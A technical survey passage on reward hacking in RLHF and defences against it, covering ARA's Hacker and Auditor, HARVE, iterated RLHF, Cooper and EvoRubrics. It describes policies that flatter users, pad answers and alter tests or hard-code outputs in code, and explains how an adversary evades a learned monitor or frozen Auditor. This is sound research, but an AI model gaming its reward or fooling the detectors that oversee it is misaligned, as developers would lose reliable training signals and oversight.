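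$$u = \frac{h_w - h_l}{\|h_w - h_l\|}, \qquad C = \frac{u^\top (h_h - h_l)}{\|h_h - h_l\|}$$

C is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in exactly the same direction as the chosen answer does. A second quantity, G, measures how far the Hacker's score exceeds the chosen answer's, relative to the gap between the original two answers:

$$G = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r_h - r_w}{|r_w - r_l|}\right), \qquad S = (1 - C)\,G$$

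(The published formulas add a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid division by zero.) An answer with a high S becomes an example of exploitation. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the Hacker's answer is probably an improvement of the usual kind. S rises to 1.8 if C is 0.1.

Like Adv-RM's filter, this one treats unusual answers as bad, in this case answers whose score comes from an unusual direction. If the three answers were equally far apart in activation space, C would be 0.5 no matter how good the Hacker's answer was, and S would be 1.0 in this example.

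The filter can also miss exploitation that matches patterns in the preference data. If annotators tended to choose answers that agreed with the user, the direction from rejected to chosen answers includes agreement, so a flattering answer has a high C. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the local preference direction, or caused by faults in the preference data, may need other remedies.

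The Auditor trains on an ordinary cross-entropy loss for telling two classes apart and a contrastive loss, which pulls its internal representations of answers in the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. The AUC measures how well it does this, as the probability that it gives a random good answer a higher A than a random exploit. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.82 with both losses and 0.76 with cross-entropy alone.

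### The Hacker's reward and the pace of the game

The Hacker trains with PPO to maximise

$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta_H\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{Hacker}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

with λ_A = 0.5 and β_H = 0.1. The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor considers the answer genuine and strongly negative when it doesn't. At A = 0.9 the Hacker loses 0.05 points, at A = 0.2 it loses 0.8, and at A = 0.01 it loses 2.3. The KL penalty discourages gibberish.

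This reward does not require the answer to be bad. Adv-RM rewards its adversarial policy for answers that a second reward model rates as low quality, while the Hacker can score just as well by writing excellent answers. The Hacker's answers are therefore probably closer to what a policy in ordinary RLHF would write, but they depend more on the filter to separate exploits from good answers.

If the Auditor improves too quickly, every answer the Hacker writes is flagged and it gets no useful signal. If the Auditor improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. The researchers use several measures to keep the two in step:

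- For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five updates of the Hacker. After that, it updates only when its average A on recent Hacker answers exceeds 0.5, which means that the Hacker is getting past it.
- A buffer holds 1,000 earlier exploits that the Auditor failed to detect, and some of the Auditor's training examples come from it. This keeps the Auditor from forgetting old tricks.
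- The Hacker trains against a slow-moving copy of the Auditor. Each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current version, so after 200 updates it has covered about 63% of the distance to an Auditor that stayed still.

The final policy's sycophancy rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.4% to 40.5% without the initial 200 steps, and to 40.7% with a buffer of 250 exploits. Setting the weight λ_A to 0.1 had a larger effect, raising the rate to 43.0%, presumably because the Auditor learns little from a Hacker that has little incentive to evade it.

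### The gated reward

In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains from the starting model. Its reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of A, minus the usual KL penalty:

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ is 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code. The table shows the calculation for four invented answers to the question about autumn leaves, with γ = 2. In the last column, the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model first converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

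| Answer | Score r | A | r·A² | σ(r)·A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| Padded explanation | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Weak but honest explanation | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.22 |
| Weak and padded explanation | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The gate works as intended for the first two answers. The padded explanation has the higher score but loses 96% of it, so the sound one gets a much higher reward. For the last two answers, the padded one gets the higher reward, because multiplying a negative score by a small number brings it closer to zero. On a prompt where every answer scores below zero, a policy would gain by writing text that the Auditor flags.

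A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which makes the problem worse. If every score were 3.5 points lower, the sound explanation would score −1.5 and the padded one −0.5. Their gated rewards would be −1.22 and −0.02, so the exploit would get the higher reward. Converting the scores to positive numbers before gating, as in the last column, avoids this.

Beigi and colleagues don't state how they scale the scores. An earlier version of their paper includes a test on answers scoring above 0.85, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89, and labels these scores as probabilities. This suggests a scale from 0 to 1, on which the gate can only lower a reward. Anyone who applies the formula to raw scores should check the scale first, since many reward models give negative scores to ordinary answers, and the gate could raise those.

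### Gating compared with retraining

The researchers tested ARA on three kinds of reward hacking. For sycophancy, they trained the reward model on Anthropic's HH data and measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For length, they had the policy write summaries and measured token count and overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L). For code gaming, the policy could solve a programming problem properly or cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. GPT-4 classified the solutions as cheating or not, and hidden tests measured how many worked on the first attempt (Pass@1).

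One baseline retrains the reward model on the Hacker's answers and then runs RLHF with no Auditor, which separates the effect of the Hacker's data from the effect of the gate. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower values are better for sycophancy, length and gaming.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Gaming (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
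| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on Hacker's data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

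Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same ranking of the last three methods on all three measures of hacking.

Retraining on the Hacker's answers achieves most of ARA's reduction in hacking without a gate. Compared with PPO, it achieves about 79% of ARA's fall in sycophancy, 85% of its fall in length and 64% of its fall in gaming. The gate's clearer advantage is that it preserves helpfulness, which fell by 8.8 points with retraining and only 0.6 with ARA. A possible reason is that retraining changes the reward model's scores for all answers, including good ones that share some feature with the exploits, while the gate hardly affects the scores of answers that the Auditor classifies as genuine.

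The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining. The Auditor learned from a Hacker that kept adapting to it, but the paper describes no new search against the reward model after it was retrained. Bukharin and colleagues needed a second round of search and retraining before their attack stopped working. A fairer baseline would also put the reward model through several rounds.

Beigi's group also ran every baseline themselves, and they probably had to reconstruct Adv-RM from the paper. Adv-RM's results depend on settings such as λ and the penalty constant. The tasks also differ from those Adv-RM was designed for. Its search finds extreme flaws such as gibberish, and a reward model that no longer rewards gibberish may still reward flattery.

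ARA's results depend considerably on its settings. On sycophancy, ARA beats retraining by 6.7 points, but setting λ_A to 0.1 removes nearly all of that advantage. The tables that compare settings use the same measures as the main results, and the researchers chose the settings with the best overall trade-off. If they made that choice on the same test examples, the main results are slightly inflated.

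Evidence from another benchmark makes GPT-4's role as the judge of cheating less worrying. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark where programming agents can easily cheat, and checks several ways of detecting cheating against human review. An LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. But a policy trained to satisfy an Auditor may drift towards the ambiguous cases, so the improvement in Pass@1 is useful supporting evidence, although it is only 1.3 points over PPO.

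### Are shared biases the reason?

Beigi and colleagues say Adv-RM did worse because it misses errors that both reward models share, in this case biases learned from the same preference data. They add that sycophancy and code gaming involve fluent, ordinary-looking text, with nothing unusual to make the two models' scores differ.

The explanation fits both Adv-RM's objective, which treats an error shared by the two reward models as real quality, and the results in the table. Adv-RM did only slightly better than the ensemble, as expected if the two methods share a blind spot. But a weak reconstruction of Adv-RM would produce the same pattern. The paper asserts the explanation without testing it directly. One test would be to check whether the second reward model also overrates the flattering answers written by the PPO policy. Another would be to repeat Adv-RM with a second reward model trained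 on different data and see whether sycophancy falls.

If the diagnosis is right, the Auditor must get its information from something other than the scores. Afrin and Shihab proved that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal a shared error. The Auditor has two other sources, the reward model's activations and the task measures that Beigi's group used to check the examples of good answers. The task measures are outside evidence, and they are available because the researchers already knew which kinds of hacking they wanted to prevent. Nobody has such a measure for an unknown bias in the preference data, and the chosen answers may contain the fault that the Auditor should detect.

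### Transfer between kinds of hacking

An Auditor would be more useful if it also detected exploits it wasn't trained on. An earlier version of the paper tested this with Llama-2-7B by training the Auditor on one kind of hacking and measuring all three. The table shows results for the final policies. Each ARA row is labeled with the kind of hacking used to train the Auditor.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Gaming (%) |
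|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 58.3 | 268 | 48.5 |
| ARA, sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| ARA, length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| ARA, code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| ARA, all three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

Detection transfers well between sycophancy and length exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy distinguished length exploits from good summaries with an AUC of 0.77, almost as high as the 0.79 of an Auditor trained on length exploits. The two kinds of exploit occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's activation space, perhaps because both make an answer look more helpful.

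The paper reports weaker but still meaningful transfer between code gaming and the other two behaviors, sycophancy and length. The KL penalty could explain most of it. ARA's training includes such a penalty, so the fair comparison is with PPO that has one too. The Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming to 48.2%, compared with 48.5% for the KL penalty alone. The Auditor trained on length did worse than the penalty alone. These results are consistent with the two Auditors' AUCs on code, 0.58 and 0.55, which are close to chance.

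Hacking itself also generalizes from one kind to another. A Hacker trained only to game code became sycophantic more often (58.7%, up from 36.2%), and one trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of programming problems, up from 4.2%. The paper claims that training on all three kinds of hacking (code gaming, sycophancy and length) produces more hacking than training on any one of them, but its figures support this only for length. Sycophancy was 68.9% after joint training and 72.4% after training on sycophancy alone, while code gaming was 59.7% after joint training and 61.3% after training on code gaming alone.

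The Auditor might learn to recognise the writer instead of the fault, because all the examples of exploitation come from the Hacker and all the good examples come from the preference data. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this of one of their verifiers. Beigi's group draws the prompts for both classes from the same distribution, so the Auditor can't use the topic to tell them apart, but it could still use the writer's style. If it recognised any text from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it should also have worked on code. It hardly did in these tests, which is some evidence against this shortcut, although programs differ from chat in so many ways that a detector of style might fail on them too.

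### Editing the reward model's last layer

*HARVE*, published in June 2026, also uses the reward model's activations, but needs no Hacker, Auditor or training. It changes only the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations, r = wᵀh. If some direction in activation space is typical of hacked answers, changing the weights can stop movement in that direction from raising the score.

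For each kind of hacking, the method takes pairs of a good answer and a hacked one and keeps only those where the reward model prefers the hacked answer. It averages the differences in activations, hacked minus good, and scales the result to length 1. With three or four such directions, and P for the projection onto the space they span, the new weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose there were only two activations, one for a confident tone and one for accuracy, with weights 2 and 1. A sound answer with activations (1, 3) scores 5, and a hacked answer with activations (3, 1) scores 7. The direction from the sound answer to the hacked one is toward more confidence and less accuracy. With α = 1, the weights become 1.5 and 1.5, and both answers score 6. With α = 1.25, the weights become 1.375 and 1.625, so the sound answer scores 6.25 and the hacked one 5.75.

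The edit multiplies the weights' component along the hacked directions by 1 − α. At α = 1 those directions no longer affect the reward, and above 1 the model penalises them. The researchers chose α separately for each of eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50 the model penalises the hacked directions one and a half times as strongly as it rewarded them before the edit.

The examples come from RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs built for the study. In 784 pairs, the questions concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini produced a hacked version of each good answer by introducing one specific flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented court cases, a missing element of a legal test, a reversed burden of proof and the removal of words such as "likely".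 The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length is a weak clue to which answer is hacked. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of how well models judge whether an answer follows instructions.

The benchmark provides indirect evidence about shared biases. When the hacked answer left out an element of a legal test, seven of the eight reward models scored the good answer higher in fewer than 70% of cases, even though the models come from different families and developers. A second reward model might often miss such an answer too. The models differed much more when the hacked answer left out expressions of uncertainty, scoring the good answer higher in 21% to 77% of cases, so disagreement between models could reveal some of those errors. Each rate comes from 70 test pairs, and the rates don't show whether the models fail on the same pairs.

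For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each reward model on the same 157 training pairs mixed with three or five times as many ordinary preference pairs. The mix with five times as many did better, and the table averages its published scores over the eight reward models. Each score is the percentage of pairs where the model prefers the good answer. The targeted flaws are the three or four on which each model did worst in the training pairs. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark, and the table gives scores for its hard set.

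| Method | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

According to the paper's table, the gains on targeted flaws are 24.0 points over the original models and 16.6 over fine-tuning, but the text gives 21.1 and 13.7. Three of the eight models got slightly worse on the other flaws, although the text says all eight improved. Fine-tuning did better on those flaws on average.

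This large gain is impressive because it came from only about 20 training pairs per kind of flaw, of which the reward model misjudged nine on average and sometimes as few as three. The edited directions also reflect more than length. They overlap with a general direction for style and elaboration (average cosine 0.40), but removing the style direction alone did not help with the targeted flaws.

The fine-tuning, however, was very light. It used 942 pairs, LoRA add-on weights and a low learning rate, and it froze the last layer, which is the only part HARVE changes. Several models hardly changed, including one Skywork model that went from 75.1% to 76.9% on its targeted flaws. RM-Mistral improved most, from 67.9% to 84.5%, not far below the 90.3% it reached with HARVE. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so RM-Bench is not a fully independent test of the edit.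 The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't show how HARVE would fare against a reward model retrained from scratch, as in Adv-RM.

A reward model can also score high on the benchmark by following a crude rule. In one published pair, a tenant asks how to fight an eviction. The good answer cites no legal authority, while the hacked one adds an invented case and a section of the California Civil Code. A reward model that penalized all citations would get this pair right, but it would also mark down a lawyer's answer with correct citations.

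### A frozen detector as a fixed target

Even with a detector added to the reward, the policy is still trained to maximise that reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* objected to reward functions that can't respond to being gamed, and a frozen Auditor can't respond either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that learned monitors catch a lot of obvious reward hacking, but that the policy then maximises the combined output of the scorer and the monitor, which is another imperfect reward function.

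Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and that ordinary RLHF puts milder pressure on it. The published settings give reason to doubt the second claim. Take the padded explanation in the earlier example, with a score of 3, and suppose a change of wording raises A from 0.2 to 0.9. The gated reward rises from 0.12 to 2.43, a gain of 2.31. For the Hacker, the same change was worth

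$$0.5 \times (\log 0.9 - \log 0.2) \approx 0.75$$

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy gains about 0.73, roughly as much as the Hacker. The policy also has a weaker KL penalty than the Hacker, 0.05 instead of 0.1, and its opponent no longer adapts. But the policy can earn a high gated reward with honest work, and the experiments suggest that this matters. When the researchers trained the Hacker on the gated reward, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, which still leaves many exploits with both a high score and a high A.

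The Auditor's errors make this possible. In the earlier version's test on 500 good answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the average A was 0.82 for the good answers and 0.19 for the exploits. These averages and an AUC of about 0.8 would be consistent with an Auditor that is nearly certain in most cases and wrong in almost one in five. An exploit that the Auditor confidently mistakes for a good answer keeps its full score, and policy training makes such answers more common.

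In the published runs, this stayed limited. With PPO alone, true performance began to fall after about 1,000 steps for code, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy. With ARA, true performance stayed much closer to the reward throughout. A stricter test would train new Hackers against the frozen Auditor and the gated reward, and count the steps they need to succeed, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifiers.

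HARVE hasn't been tested even in ordinary policy training with RLHF, which its researchers list among the study's limitations. Since the edited weights penalise the hacked directions, a policy could raise its score by moving the opposite way. For example, if a reward model is edited to stop favouring answers without "likely" and "generally", it might teach a policy to hedge every sentence.

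## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

In RLHF, the policy already searches for the reward model's mistakes, so a developer can treat it as the adversary and correct the reward model during training. Adv-RM, by contrast, runs its attacks in separate rounds before the policy trains. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers made reward hacking much milder but did not end it. Updating the reward model at every step prevented a collapse on math problems, where an answer key supplied the labels. On medical questions without an answer key, a similar method worked well only when it used criteria written by experts.

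### Fresh human labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared short video clips of the agent's behaviour to train the reward model, and kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. This may be because clips of an unskilled agent probably show many lost points and few won ones.

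Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to chatbots in 2022, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new comparisons, a method now called iterated RLHF. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai's group wanted to correct unreliable scores for the highest-scoring answers, which were rare in the original data. The group restarted the policy from the initial model in each round.

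### The loop as a game

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe iterated RLHF as a game. Their main subject is learned simulators of physical environments, which a policy can exploit in much the same way as a reward model. With R for the true reward, R̂ for the reward model and V for a policy's expected reward, the goal is

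$$\min_{\hat R}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big|V_\pi(R) - V_\pi(\hat R)\big|$$

The reward player fits a reward model to all the human data collected so far. The policy player then trains a policy to find the largest exploit, people compare the policy's answers with others, and their comparisons join the data for the next round. A program can measure a simulator's error by comparing its predictions with what happens, but a reward model's error is unknown until people judge the answers. The game therefore helps to choose which answers to label, but people still have to label them.

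Dann and colleagues say this is arguably the formal objective of iterated RLHF, but an ordinary policy maximises the score, not the error. The table gives invented values for three answers to the question about autumn leaves.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Padded, wrong explanation | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sound explanation in an unusual style | 3 | −3 | 6 |

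Training makes the policy more likely to give the ordinary sound explanation, which the reward model scores correctly, and less likely to give the unusual one, where the reward model's error is largest. Annotators would therefore rarely see good answers that the reward model underrates, which REFORM searches for. The formula also needs a fixed zero point for the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide.

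### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues, at University College London and the UK AI Security Institute, tested iterated RLHF in a simulation like the one Gao's group used. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the trained reward models 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

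In the first round, the gold score collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, with the policy restarting each time, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances, and the trained reward model agreed much more closely with the gold model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design.

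They compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies over from one round to the next.

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds, the latest round, or a sample from every round | Using all rounds was clearly best |
| Reward models | The latest, the mean or minimum of all scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference between small reward models |
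| Policy | None (restart), the latest policy, or a blend of old and new weights | Restarting was most reliable |

Using all the data gives the fourth reward model 4,000 preference pairs instead of 1,000, so the advantage could come from quantity. But training on only the latest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse. That reward model had no more data than the one in the first round, so the fresh answers themselves must have helped. A sample from every round, also 1,000 pairs in total, did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. The further gain from using all the data therefore seems to come mostly from having more of it. Using all the data also means that each new reward model takes longer to train than the last.

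A developer with plenty of data might see smaller gains, because the first reward model here was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. In Gao's experiments, reward models trained on that few did little better than chance. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human annotators.

Combining reward models from different rounds became more useful as model size increased. At 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, taking the mean or the minimum of their scores came close to matching training on all the data.

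The policy used to start each round mattered because a better reward model did not repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier one. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation. Restarting discards what the policy learned from the old reward model's mistakes, but it also discards useful progress. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this loss limits how good the final policy can become.

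### Correcting the scorer at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step. This is far too often for human labelling, so a program called Math-Verify supplies the labels. It uses mathematics problems with reference answers. The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution.

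The program is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%, but it recognised only 63% of the set's 549 correct solutions. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to pick good solutions and use VerifyRM to score the policy.

At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and VerifyRM scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then updates the policy using each score's difference from its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Cooper then picks a solution that the program accepts and has another language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. If the program rejects the rewrite, the two solutions form a preference pair for training VerifyRM.

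That last check uses the program's less reliable verdict. In the test set, 204 of the 738 rejected solutions, or 28%, were correct. The proportion of mislabelled rewrites is probably lower, because the language model is told to introduce an error and starts from a solution in a format the program could read.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
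|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| VerifyRM, updated by Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports an average of 38.91 for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.2. By either figure, the policy became much worse than the starting model. Its training reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120 while accuracy fell. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

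Cooper's advantage over Math-Verify alone is only half a point for each model, so a developer with an answer key gains little from adding the reward model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that updating a reward model during training can keep it usable, since the same reward model leads to collapse when it is left fixed.

This result is surprising because the rejected answers in the data are all rewrites of correct solutions and never include the policy's exploits. Hong and colleagues argue that the reward model closes off exploits by adapting as the policy changes. Alternatively, pairs of similar solutions with different answers may simply teach it to pay more attention to the final answer. Training a reward model on the same pairs beforehand, then keeping it fixed while the policy trains, would help separate the two explanations. VerifyRM's accuracy on the test set stayed near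 89.7% throughout, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the benefit.

Cooper also has no obvious way to recover once hacking is complete, which is when the reward model most needs correcting. If all 16 solutions to a problem are gibberish, the program accepts none of them, so there is no pair to train on and the reward model skips that problem.

### EvoRubrics: criteria that change with the policy

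Many questions have no reference answer, but responses to them can be graded with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves, because more answers meet all its criteria and receive the same score. The policy may also learn to satisfy the rubric's wording without improving its answers. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a rubric writer alongside the policy.

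Both start from the same Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each has its own LoRA add-on weights. For every medical question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of the rubric's positive points. This gives a matrix in which S_ij is the score of answer i under rubric j. For M answers and N rubrics, the policy's reward for an answer is its average over the rubrics:

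$$r_i^{\mathrm{pol}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{ij}$$

The rubric writer's reward has four parts with equal weight:

- **Discrimination** is the standard deviation of the scores a rubric gives to the answers:

$$r_j^{\mathrm{disc}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(S_{ij}-\bar S_j\big)^2}$$

- **Diversity** measures how much the criteria within a rubric differ in meaning.
- **Alignment** is the judge's rating of how similar the rubric is to one written by experts.
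- **Constructiveness** measures whether the rubric helps the policy revise its answers. It is the average rise in their scores under the expert rubric.

GRPO then updates both models. The table shows invented scores for four answers and three rubrics.

| Answer | Easy rubric | Good rubric | Rubric favouring length | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Vague | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
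| Padded | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.26 | |

The easy rubric gets no discrimination reward because it gives every answer the same score. The rubric favouring length gets almost as much as the good one, and it gives the policy a higher reward for the padded answer than for the sound one. Discrimination depends only on how far apart the scores are, so a rubric that ranked the answers in the opposite order would get the same amount. Alignment and constructiveness reward the right order, but both depend on the expert rubrics.

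Unless the code limits the scores, the formula may also let the rubric writer earn more reward by making penalties large than by choosing better criteria. A rubric with five criteria worth 1 point each and five worth −10 can produce scores from 1 down to −10. If two answers scored 1 and two scored −10, discrimination would be 5.5, while diversity and alignment can't exceed 1.

Some rubrics from training are faulty. For a question about warning signs in severe throat swelling, one rubric subtracts 6 points if the answer gives clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 if it lists specific medical signs. Its positive criteria total 32 points, so an answer could gain 6/32, or about 0.19, by leaving out the emergency instructions. Averaging over four rubrics reduces the damage only if the others don't contain the same mistake.

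The rubric writer is given the question but not the policy's answers, so it can't write a criterion against an exploit that has just appeared. New exploits affect its criteria only through its reward. Both models update at every step, but the rubric writer's learning rate is a quarter of the policy's, so its criteria may still lag behind.

### What EvoRubrics gained

Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert rubrics, and tested on 1,000 hard ones. RaR-Medicine is a separate medical benchmark, MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench tests instruction following. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Scores are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10.

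| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Guided by expert rubrics, the method outperformed the fixed rubrics on all four benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 42.3% on HealthBench, compared with 38.3% for fixed rubrics. It scored 7.48 on MT-Bench, below the untrained model's 8.04.

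Without expert rubrics, the HealthBench score still rose, but the other three scores fell below those of both the original model and the fine-tuned version that reinforcement learning started from. In this version, constructiveness measures whether a revised answer scores better under the same rubric that guided the revision. A rubric that rewarded length could therefore score well on constructiveness by making answers longer. Ding and colleagues present the HealthBench gain as evidence that the game can supply its own learning signal. The drops in the other three scores suggest that this signal can teach the policy behaviours that help with little besides the training task.

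Freezing the rubric writer also beat using fixed expert rubrics, though by less than the full method did, so part of the gain comes from using generated rubrics rather than from training the two models against each other. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the policy may also have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

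The trained rubric writer was a weak evaluator by itself. On 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences, a judge using rubrics from the 4-billion-parameter model agreed with people 51.9% of the time, and one using rubrics from the larger model agreed 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about three percentage points. A rubric writer can therefore help train a policy even if it doesn't reliably identify the answer people prefer.

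Training took 60.5 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 33.9 hours with fixed expert rubrics. Most of the extra time went to running the judge, which had to score every answer under every rubric.

### Cycling, forgetting and repeated tricks

Suppose a reward model overrates both padding and flattery, and padding scores higher, so the policy learns to pad. If the developer retrains the reward model from scratch on only the latest answers, it learns to penalise padding but still overrates flattery, so the next policy learns to flatter. The following round's data contain flattering answers but few padded ones, so the new reward model overrates padding again and the policy can return to padding.

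Keeping old examples breaks this cycle, and the Auditor keeps a buffer of earlier exploits for the same reason. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, mixing old and new data helped only slightly when the total amount of data stayed the same. Forgetting may therefore have been a minor problem over four rounds, though it could matter more in a longer run with more varied exploits.

Cycling can also occur when neither player forgets anything. In a simple game, one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is at zero for both. If each takes gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

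$$x' = x - \eta y,\quad y' = y + \eta x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The players circle the equilibrium and move further away with every step. At η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

Dann and colleagues prove that a regularised version of their simulator game converges if the players use suitable learning algorithms. After T rounds, the remaining gap is at most the sum of the players' regrets divided by T. A player's regret is how much worse it did in total than if it had made the best single choice in every round. If each of the two players had a regret of √T, the bound would be 2/√T, which is 1 after four rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. Iterated RLHF with human labels has few rounds, so a result of this kind guarantees little in practice.

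The theorem also concerns the average of the players' strategies over all rounds. The latest model, which is the one a developer usually releases, can still cycle while that average settles, although Dann and colleagues say that the theorem rules out cycling. The proof assumes that the payoff is convex in one player's strategy and concave in the other's, which is generally not true of neural networks when the strategies are their weights.

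Their experiments suggest that limiting the weight given to adversarial examples can make such games steadier. They trained a simulator of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and gave extra weight to examples where an adversary had found errors. With the weights capped at 3, the error in the most difficult regions was 0.077. With a cap of 10, it was 0.119 and varied more between runs, while ordinary training without the adversary gave 0.140. Adv-RM's results also got worse when its training data contained too many adversarial pairs. Both cases suggest that giving adversarial examples too much influence can make a scorer worse, though a robot simulator is only a loose analogy for a reward model.

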